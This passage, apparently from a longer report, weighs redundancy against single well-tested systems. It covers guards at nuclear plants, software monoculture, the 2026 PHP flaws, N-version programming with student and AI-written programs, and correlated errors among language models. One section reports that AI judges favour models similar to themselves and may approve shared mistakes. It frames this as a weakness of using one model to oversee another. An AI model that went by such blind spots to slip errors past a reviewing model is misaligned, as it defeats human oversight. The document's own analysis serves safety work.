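Many people would rather cut overlapping and spare systems and spend the money on one system that experts build, test and watch closely. They accept that it will sometimes fail, but they argue that every extra system brings its own flaws and changes how people behave, so a service with more safeguards can end up less safe.

### How safeguards can backfire

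After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards could make the plants less secure.

First, a safeguard can cause the failure it should prevent. For example, an armed guard who knows the plant might be working with thieves. If one guard in a thousand is disloyal, a plant with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one disloyal guard, and a plant with a hundred has about a 9.5% chance.

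Safety measures added to machines can also cause failures. The designers of Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, added metal plates at the bottom of the vessel as a late safety measure, to spread out the fuel if it melted. In 1966 one of the plates came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which discusses the Fermi accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and where one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. A safety device is one more part that can interact with the others. On this view, adding devices to such a system may only change the kind of accident it has.

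Sagan's second reason is that guardians rely on one another. In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman's reply was ambiguous, the lead pilot took it as a yes, and the crew of a radar plane monitoring the area did not step in.

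Adding a second guard can make security worse if each guard relies on the other. Suppose one guard working alone catches 90% of intruders. Two guards who stay equally alert and miss intruders independently would catch 99%. But if each relaxes and catches only 65%, together they catch about 88%, which is less than one guard alone. The second guard helps only if each still catches more than about 68%.

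Third, people take more risks when they feel protected. Perrow's example was marine radar, which lets captains see other ships in fog, so they are tempted to sail faster. A worse case is the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had two rubber rings in each joint, the second as a backup. NASA had stopped classifying the joint as redundant in 1982, because the second ring might not seal once the joint flexed under pressure. Yet the night before the launch in January 1986, the rockets' manufacturer counted on the second ring when it withdrew its objection to launching in the cold. The cold had stiffened both rings, and the shuttle broke apart.

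Taking more risk can be reasonable. If radar lets ships go faster in fog with no more collisions than before, their owners have given up a possible gain in safety for speed, which may be what they wanted. But people at NASA took more risk because they relied on protection they didn't have.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation shows that the effects are possible, but their size at a real plant depends on how often guards are disloyal or inattentive. Sagan accepted that his argument calls for careful thought about the number of guards and doesn't prove that adding some would be useless. A hospital can measure at least one of the effects by slipping cases with known errors into the triage queue and checking whether nurses catch fewer of them after the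 hospital adds a second model.

### The argument over Microsoft

Computer security experts had a similar dispute about monoculture, where many users rely on the same system or on systems with the same weaknesses. In 2003 almost all personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that this dominance was itself a security risk because one attack could work nearly everywhere. According to the digital rights group EDRi, they wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. Daniel Geer's employer, the security company @stake, dismissed him over the report, saying he had released it without approval.

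One of his co-authors, Bruce Schneier, later described several flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Running a second operating system takes more money and expertise, though not twice as much, and one system secured by experts is much safer than two set up by less expert staff. He also thought that two systems offer little of the protection that crops get from hundreds of varieties. Schneier considered a diverse network less secure because an attacker can choose which component to attack, so the network is roughly as secure as its weakest component.

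Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into any given system. If every machine runs the same system, the owner has a 10% chance of losing them all. If five different systems each run on a fifth of the machines, and the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of breaking into at least one system, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking into all five. The owner loses 10% of the machines on average either way, but diversity makes total loss much rarer and partial losses more common.

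That trade is attractive only if the attacker can't get from one machine to the next. If the machines trust each other and a break-in at one gives access to the rest, the owner of the five systems has a 41% chance of losing everything.

The computer scientists Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that the usual warning about monocultures oversimplifies. Their analysis grew out of a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to run virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports the findings, which depend on what the attacker exploits:

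| What the attacker exploits | If all machines run one system | If machines run different systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in how a machine is set up | Experts can set it up carefully once | Some machines will almost certainly have mistakes |
| Flaws in the software itself | One attack works on every machine | One attack works on some machines |
| Trust between machines | The attacker has one set of flaws to try | The attacker can enter through whichever machine is weakest |

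The workshop advised going ahead with the monoculture because its participants believed that attackers most often got in through set-up mistakes. Schneider's report acknowledges that they had no data on this. It also predicts that once the set-up mistakes are gone, attackers will turn to software flaws, to which a monoculture is especially vulnerable.

Birman and Schneider's answer to such flaws is artificial diversity. Every machine runs the same program, but each copy arranges its memory at random, so an attack that relies on one arrangement usually fails on another. This costs far less than maintaining several systems. However, it is not guaranteed to stop an attack, and it typically turns a break-in into a crash, which is of little help to a service that has to stay up. Microsoft announced this kind of protection for Windows Vista in 2006, and Geer felt "total vindication", according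 to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

Identical systems can help protect each other. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed having many copies of one program watch for flaws and attacks and warn the others when they detect one. Such a warning is much less useful to someone running a different program.

A hospital that adds a second AI supplier faces most of these problems. It has to set up a second account correctly, and if the second supplier also gets access to patient records, a thief could steal them from either company. The hospital can limit that risk by sending the backup only what triage requires. Artificial diversity has no obvious equivalent for a model's medical mistakes. A single model's answers also vary at random, but polling it repeatedly didn't help in triage.

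### The PHP emergency

Two flaws in PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites, tested these arguments in October 2026. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. In the more thoroughly demonstrated one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could cause PHP to leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer first noticed the memory problem in 2024 while fixing a different issue that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team worked out several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus but couldn't agree on a fix, and work stopped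 and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

The security firm Calif began an audit using AI on 30 July 2026. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The security firm Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. The foundation made the repair its top priority. The plan was to get fixes to the biggest hosting companies before publishing them on 21 October (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*).

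News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were released. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the release, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. On 20 October the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. The PHP Foundation accused the software company Chainguard of breaking the embargo, according to Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*. The fixes came out on 21 October, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

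The feared wave of break-ins did not follow. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted about 209,000 attempts by 28 October but only two confirmed successes, both against machines that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted.

Those who favour a few well-made systems can point out that auditors from several organisations examined the same code, and that four releases fixed every version the project still supports. If ten languages had shared the web equally, each would have had its own flaws and needed auditors. Those who favour diversity can reply that one mistake exposed most of the web at once, while websites written in other languages were unaffected.

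The details weaken the first case more than the second. Concentrating protection on one system works only if somebody pays for that protection. PHP's wide use hadn't brought that funding, since a small group of volunteers and contractors looks after its security (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Wide use also made the repair harder, because so many extensions depended on the code that had to change.

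The one set of official fixes also leaves out PHP versions 8.1 and older, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, although the flaws go back to version 5.4. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the day of the release finding out whether they used PHP and where to get the right package. The good outcome was also partly due to luck. Whittaker credits the early work with hosting companies but adds that the flaws were hard to exploit.

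An AI company can repair a model faster than this because the model runs on the company's servers and customers have nothing to install. The argument for a single repair is therefore stronger for AI than for PHP, although a bad change can reach every customer just as quickly.

There was also some diversity in how people found the flaws. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz worked separately on one piece of software and between them found several ways to exploit it. A hospital could similarly keep one triage model and have several independent groups test it.

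### One model, tested well

The clearest advantage of using a single AI model is that it can be tested more thoroughly. Suppose a hospital can afford to have physicians check 1,000 answers, and a model makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 500. If the hospital uses all 1,000 checks on one model, it has about an 86% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. If it divides the checks equally among five models, each gets 200, and the chance of seeing a mistake this common in any given model is about 33%.

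This overstates how much extra work variety takes when the hospital knows the right answers in advance. It can then run the same 1,000 cases on all five models and have a computer mark the answers, so the second model takes much less work to test than the first. Other work is harder to share between models, because staff have to learn how each one tends to go wrong.

The extra models may also make the answers worse. Suppose three models vote on whether a patient is an emergency. One is right 95% of the time and the others 70%, and they err independently. The majority is right in these cases:

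| Models that are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 46.55% |
| The best one and one of the others | 0.95 × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 39.9% |
| Only the two weaker ones | 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 2.45% |
| **Total** | **88.9%** |

The hospital would have made fewer errors with the best model alone. The weaker models correct it on 2.45% of cases but wrongly outvote it on 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 8.55%, so the error rate rises from 5% to 11.1%.

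More generally, let the best model be right with probability p and each of the others with probability q. Voting helps only if

(1 − p)q² > p(1 − q)².

If three models err independently and the best is right 95% of the time, the other two must each be right more than about 81% of the time for a majority vote to beat the best model alone. Von Neumann's calculation doesn't show this problem because it assumes three equally reliable copies.

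The hospital could instead weight the votes by accuracy. If the models err independently, the best rule gives each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that model's accuracy. The 95% model then gets a weight of 2.94 and each 70% model gets 0.85, so the 95% model outvotes the other two combined. Accuracy goes back to 95%, but the weaker models no longer affect any decision.

The weaker models can still be useful as an alarm. Both disagree with the best model in 11% of cases (8.55% where it is right and 2.45% where it is wrong), and these include 49% of its errors. If a nurse reviewed only these patients and always judged them correctly, the error rate would fall from 5% to about 2.6%. So the example is a good argument against simple voting with weak models, but not against using them as an alarm. The alarm only helps if a nurse has time to respond, and it catches fewer errors if the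 models tend to make the same ones.

### Dividing the training data

A company that trains models faces a similar choice, because dividing its data among several models leaves less for each. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this choice for models trained on other models' text. Such training is increasingly common because AI writes more and more of the internet.

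Hodel and West began with identical copies of a small language model and trained them further on Wikipedia text. In one arrangement a single model got all the text, and in the others 2, 4 or 16 models got equal shares with no overlap. Each model then wrote new text, which Hodel and West pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the same models as their next training material. They repeated this for ten rounds. After each round they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text that was not in their training data, and averaged the score over the group.

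The best number of models depended on the number of rounds counted. A single model had the best average score over the first two or three rounds because it had the most data, but its predictions then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models did best. When the models had 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, sixteen did best over ten rounds.

Hodel and West argue that the decline happens because a model loses some of what it has learned and can't recover it from its own writing. Another model's text is more useful to it than its own because the other model may have kept the missing part. Adding models that were too similar did not prevent the decline.

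The single model's early lead also depended on how the experiment created variety. When Hodel and West paired models from two families on the same data, the pair did better from the start than two models from one family. Splitting a fixed supply of data therefore has an early disadvantage that other kinds of variety may avoid.

The experiment only loosely resembles the AI industry. Today's leading models are thousands of times larger than the ones it used, and in its main runs AI text replaced all the human text after the first round. Replacing 10% of the AI text with real text in each round narrowed the differences but hardly changed the best number of models. More seriously, rival companies probably train on much of the same internet data, so four companies' models may not be as varied as Hodel and West's four.

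The result also matters less to a hospital choosing a model this year, because its choice is like the first round, where the model with the most data is best. The benefits of variety appear several generations later and go to everyone using models then, whichever one the hospital bought.

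## Whether independently written programs fail independently

N-version programming works best when separately written programs fail on different inputs, but Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that they will tend to fail on the same ones. Two experiments forty years apart measured how often this happens, the first with programs written by students and the second with programs written by AI coding agents.

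### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and returns 241 true-or-false results. A program failed on an input if it crashed or any of its 241 results differed from a reference program's.

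The students wrote their programs alone, in Pascal, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the mistakes that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, which they likened to about twenty years of real use.

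Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 joint failures on average, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

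Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the total suggests. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently at the same rates, they would have been expected to share about 0.3 failures.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, each program had to detect when three points lie on a straight line. The angle at the second point is then 180 degrees if that point is between the other two, and zero if it is at one end. More than one student forgot the second case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

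Programs that contain the same mistake don't always fail together, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also cited their own experiment with six flight-control programs, in which only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

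In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because a vote compares outputs, and some of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs also rejected independence. It used a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics had worked on it.

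The critics were right that a better development process reduces faults. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that a later flight-control experiment with stricter procedures and much more testing left about 0.5 faults per thousand lines of code, compared with about 3 in Knight and Leveson's programs. None of the remaining faults came from the specification. This shows that shared faults can become rarer, but not that the remaining failures are independent.

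Bishop also gives a reason why the launch program may be close to a worst case. The program often combines conditions with "or", so an error in one condition has no effect on the result if another condition is true. Suppose all the conditions should be false on 10% of inputs, and each of two programs independently has a 1% chance of wrongly making one of them true. The error is visible only on that 10%, so each program visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. Both visibly fail on 10% × 1% × 1% = 0.001% of inputs. That is ten times the 0.0001% expected if the visible failures were independent, even though the errors themselves are independent.

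Bishop estimates the possible effect in the launch program at a factor of ten to a hundred. That could explain much of the tenfold excess across all 27 programs, but it could hardly explain the pair that shared 323 failures, which failed together about a thousand times as often as chance would predict. For someone relying on a backup, joint failures matter equally whether they come from shared mistakes or from the structure of the problem.

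### The same experiment with AI agents

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification, word for word, to AI coding agents. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and asked each model for a program in each of three languages: Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others delivered no program or one that crashed immediately.

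In the million-input test, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a much larger share than among the students' programs. Joint failures occurred on 429 inputs, compared with the expected 115.

Most of the failures came from one geometry problem. Two of the conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead used the circumscribed circle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees, but they can be very different if the triangle is nearly flat. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this bug would report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, although they do.

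The bug appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' models. Of the 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, 87 came from different agent systems and 81 were in different languages. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, had concluded from the students' faults that minor changes in how programmers work would do little to prevent such failures. The AI experiment supports this conclusion for the choice of programming language.

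The choice of agent system mattered in one respect, since all eleven Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests also passed the million-input test.

### What voting bought

Voting worked well for the student programs, even though they sometimes failed together. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that the average group of three failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for the average single program.

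Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs. A single program failed 387.44 times on average, compared with 130.99 times for a group.

| Failures in a million inputs | Students' programs | AI agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average group of three | 37 | 131 |
| Average group of three, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

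The AI programs were individually better than the student programs but gained much less from voting, which cut failures by a factor of 3 instead of 19. This is probably because the AI programs' main mistake was more widespread. In Bishop's tally, no fault appeared in more than four of the 27 student programs. The published totals for the AI programs are exactly what they would be if 18 of the 48 had failed on the same 419 inputs.

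Shared bugs can account for all the groups that failed. If 18 programs share a bug, 5,406 of the possible groups contain at least two of them and will give the wrong answer on the inputs that trigger it. Another 46 groups contain two programs that share a smaller bug, which affects ten inputs. The total is 5,452 groups, or about 31%, exactly the number that failed at least once. The other 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

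One very bad program makes the average gain from voting look larger than it was for most of the others. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures of the 48 programs combined. Without it, the average single program would have failed on about 173 inputs and the average group of three on about 123, so voting would have removed less than a third of the failures.

Voting removed every failure that only one program had, and no group failed on more than 419 inputs. This is valuable to a buyer who might otherwise have picked the worst program. But voting did little about the shared bug, and helped only because most of the programs didn't have it. If 30 of the 48 had had it, voting would have made things worse, because about 69% of groups would have given wrong answers on the inputs that triggered it, compared with 62.5% of single programs.

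Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results are good evidence that voting can help even when programs don't fail independently, but they come from a single programming problem, and the size of the benefit depends heavily on one program.

### More problems and more models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming contest problems in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed basic tests and counted a remaining program as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem.

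On average, a single program was reliable 88% of the time. A majority vote of three raised this to 90%, and a vote of five to 91%. Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have improved reliability if the programs had failed independently. Voting achieved 43% of that improvement with three programs and 44% with five.

Using different models helped more than any other variation tested. Five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Five programs in the same language achieved 37%, and five written with the same style of prompt achieved 42%, so changing the language or the prompt added little. Some combinations did much better than average, such as groups of five drawn from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which achieved 69%. This suggests that a buyer can gain a lot by measuring which models fail together before choosing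 a pair.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of these failures had the same cause. The programs relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. Programs that fail on different tests may therefore share a weakness that other inputs would expose.

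The study didn't include the largest models available at the time, and stronger models tended to share fewer failures with other models, so its results may be too pessimistic for the best current models. But contest problems are short and precisely worded, and Nogueira and colleagues expect programs to be no more independent on the longer, vaguer tasks of ordinary software work.

### Several ordinary programs or one good one

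Programs whose failures are correlated can still be worth having. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that a buyer should compare several ordinary programs with the single better program that the same money could buy, rather than with an ideal set of independent programs. He concluded that several programs were significantly better than even the best single programs of the time, especially where failure is expensive. The student programs partly support this argument, since their improvement by a factor of 19 is large, although independence would have given a factor of several hundred.

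Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues tested this on the student programs by removing the worst ones, one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The advantage first fell from a factor of 19 to 7, then rose to more than 40 once they had removed about ten programs. The NASA programs showed nearly the opposite pattern. In the conditions where single programs were most reliable, voting among three programs only about halved the failure rate compared with a single program, while in one of the harder conditions it cut the rate by a factor of 64. Littlewood and colleagues therefore saw no way to predict how much voting would help a particular project.

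When somebody can identify a good program, the AI results favour using it alone. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS alone was reliable 98% of the time, and no combination of models did better. In the launch experiment, any of the 27 programs that never failed would have been at least as good as every group of three.

But good programs are hard to identify. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance tests could not separate the programs with the circle bug from the perfect ones. A tester would need about 7,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the bug, and would also need to know the right answers.

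Extra programs may be most useful in testing, because a tester can compare their outputs without knowing the right answers. Two programs with the circle bug outvote a correct third program, but its output still differs from theirs. Only about 5% of the possible groups of three consist entirely of programs with the bug. In the other groups that contain it, a tester who ran enough inputs and investigated every disagreement would find it. Bishop reports that this kind of comparison found 31 of 33 known faults in programs for protecting a nuclear reactor.

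AI also makes this approach cheaper. Writing a second and third program used to multiply a project's cost, but a coding agent can now write each one for little money. Most of the remaining cost is the labor of investigating where the programs disagree.

A running system can also use disagreement between its programs as an alarm. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. This works only if stopping is safe, as it was on the A310, where the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing.

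### The specification

The programs in each of these experiments had different authors but the same specification, so they all had to solve the same hard parts. The launch specification clearly requires the three points to fit "within or on a circle", yet many AI agents chose the wrong circle. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this bug looks more like the result of a tempting shortcut through a hard problem.

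A specification can also be misleading. The glossary in Knight and Leveson's specification allows programmers to measure an angle either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both directions give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the program compares numbers to only six significant digits, so the answers can differ in borderline cases. Some programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed because they measured the angle in a different direction from the reference program. Knight and Leveson had believed that none of the shared faults in their own experiment came from ambiguity, since they had corrected the specification after an earlier project used it.

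Specification faults are also harder to remove by testing, because people usually write the tests from the same specification. Bishop describes an experiment with three reactor-protection programs in which only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them were specification faults.

Different authors do give some protection against a vague specification, because they may interpret it differently. In another reactor project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program. Comparing the finished programs revealed only faults caused by gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Five of these faults affected one program each, and two affected two programs each.

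That protection disappears when the specification is clear but wrong, as when it left out the flight path of Ariane 5. Every competent programmer then builds in the same mistake, and the programs all vote for the same wrong answer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that such errors pass every check that compares a program with its specification. A hospital would have this problem if it instructed two triage models to treat chest pain as urgent only in patients over 50. If both models followed the instruction, they would agree that a 35-year-old having a heart attack could wait.

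Bishop's remedy is to add a safeguard that does a different job, rather than another program that does the same one. For example, a nurse could call every patient who was told to wait, to ask whether their symptoms had got worse. That call could catch the heart attack even though both models had followed their instructions.

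## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

The coding experiments compared programs that AI models wrote, but a hospital with two triage models needs to know whether the models' own answers are wrong for the same patients. Researchers have compared hundreds of models on the same questions, but disagree about how much of the overlap in errors comes from the models and how much from the questions.

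### Agreement on wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two leaderboards that rank models on multiple-choice tests. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and HuggingFace's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. The average on Helm was 60%.

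A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time, which Kim and colleagues use as their baseline. Most HuggingFace questions have ten options, which lowers the baseline to 12.7%, but when two models were both wrong on a HuggingFace question, they gave the same answer 42% of the time.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If two models choose independently and option i attracts a share pᵢ of each model's wrong answers, they agree with probability Σpᵢ² when both are wrong. With three equally tempting options, that is 3 × (1/3)², or 33%. If one option attracts 75% and the others 12.5% each, it is 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or about 59%. So one especially tempting wrong option in each question could produce nearly all the agreement on Helm, even between unrelated models.

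The hospital has a problem in either case, because it relies on disagreement between its models to warn of mistakes. If its triage models behaved like an average pair on Helm, it would get no warning for 60% of the patients that both models got wrong. The hospital couldn't use this figure to estimate how many patients both models would get wrong, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions where both had failed.

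Tempting wrong answers can't easily explain why models from the same company agree more. On HuggingFace, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added nearly 8. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often, whichever companies made them. Tempting wrong answers might explain this effect of accuracy, because a very accurate model may fail only on questions that have an unusually tempting one.

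One pair of Helm models gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A buyer would have gained almost no variety by choosing both, even though they came from different companies, Google and Writer, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared some of the models' ratings with their own. The models' errors were again strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings, which would look like errors that all the models share.

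They then simulated 20 firms that recruit for the same job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those people were probably poor candidates, so this isn't a count of mistakes. In a related simulation where each firm could hire one person, the firms hired the best candidates when they all used the latest models. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection of models, but their better accuracy outweighed this.

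### Correcting for accuracy

Two very good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring right answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the answers and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

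Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, and they would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%. They would therefore agree by chance on about 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, their agreement score, κ, is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means that they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as similar.

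Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests they used, and in all 14 subjects of one test.

Similarity also affects how well one model can check another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge whether other models' written answers were right, without giving them the correct answers. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers to be right, and 67% of a large Llama's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51%. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after the analysis controlled for accuracy. If a hospital uses a second model to review the first one's decisions, the second could therefore approve the mistakes that both tend to make.

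### Hard questions

Both studies compare real models with imaginary ones whose chance of being right is the same on every question. Eckhardt and Lee's work on software shows that this comparison is flawed, because independent models can agree more often than it predicts when some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models always get half the questions right, and on the other half each is right 60% of the time, independently. Each model is then right on 80% overall. If each question has only two options, the models agree on all of the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. The formula predicts 68% agreement by chance and gives κ = 0.25, even though neither model's answer to any question depends on the other's.

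Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data with an allowance for difficulty. Nikhil Garg is an author of both this paper and Kim and colleagues' study. They used a method from educational testing in which the probability that model j gets item i right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how strongly ability matters for that item. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. Only agreement beyond what the formula predicts counts as excess.

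With this allowance, the excess agreement shrank substantially. On Helm, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative for some pairs. On HuggingFace, the models still formed clusters that matched their developers and model families, and differences in subject knowledge didn't explain the clusters. So those models share some weaknesses that come from their origins.

The Helm result is harder to interpret because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method will treat those questions as hard and find no unexplained agreement. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which looked unrelated when analysed alone but similar once the data included models from other companies. They conclude that Helm can't be used to determine whether its models share blind spots. They also prove that a sufficiently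 flexible method can explain away any pattern of agreement, so the analyst has to decide in advance what counts as a legitimate explanation.

To check the effect of difficulty, Goel and colleagues had instead sorted questions by the share of models that got them right. They found that similarity was almost the same at every level. This suggests that difficulty doesn't cause similarity to rise with accuracy, but it doesn't show how much of the overall similarity would remain after Jo and colleagues' correction.

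### Forecasts of real events

Most real work, unlike a multiple-choice test, doesn't come with a list of options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

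The models' training data might have included some of the outcomes. Spiro marked a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct outcome a probability of at least 95%. Removing these questions, which made up 27% of the total, changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. This check would miss questions that had leaked to only one or two models.

A bigger weakness is that independent forecasters don't score zero on this measure. Suppose two people know nothing about the events and each toss a coin to decide whether to say 30% or 70%. If half the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.04. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. That is higher than for any pair of models in the study. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters,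 whose errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from earlier research. A fairer test would calculate the correlation between individual people's errors on these 568 questions.

All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts can't remove this error because they all err in the same direction.

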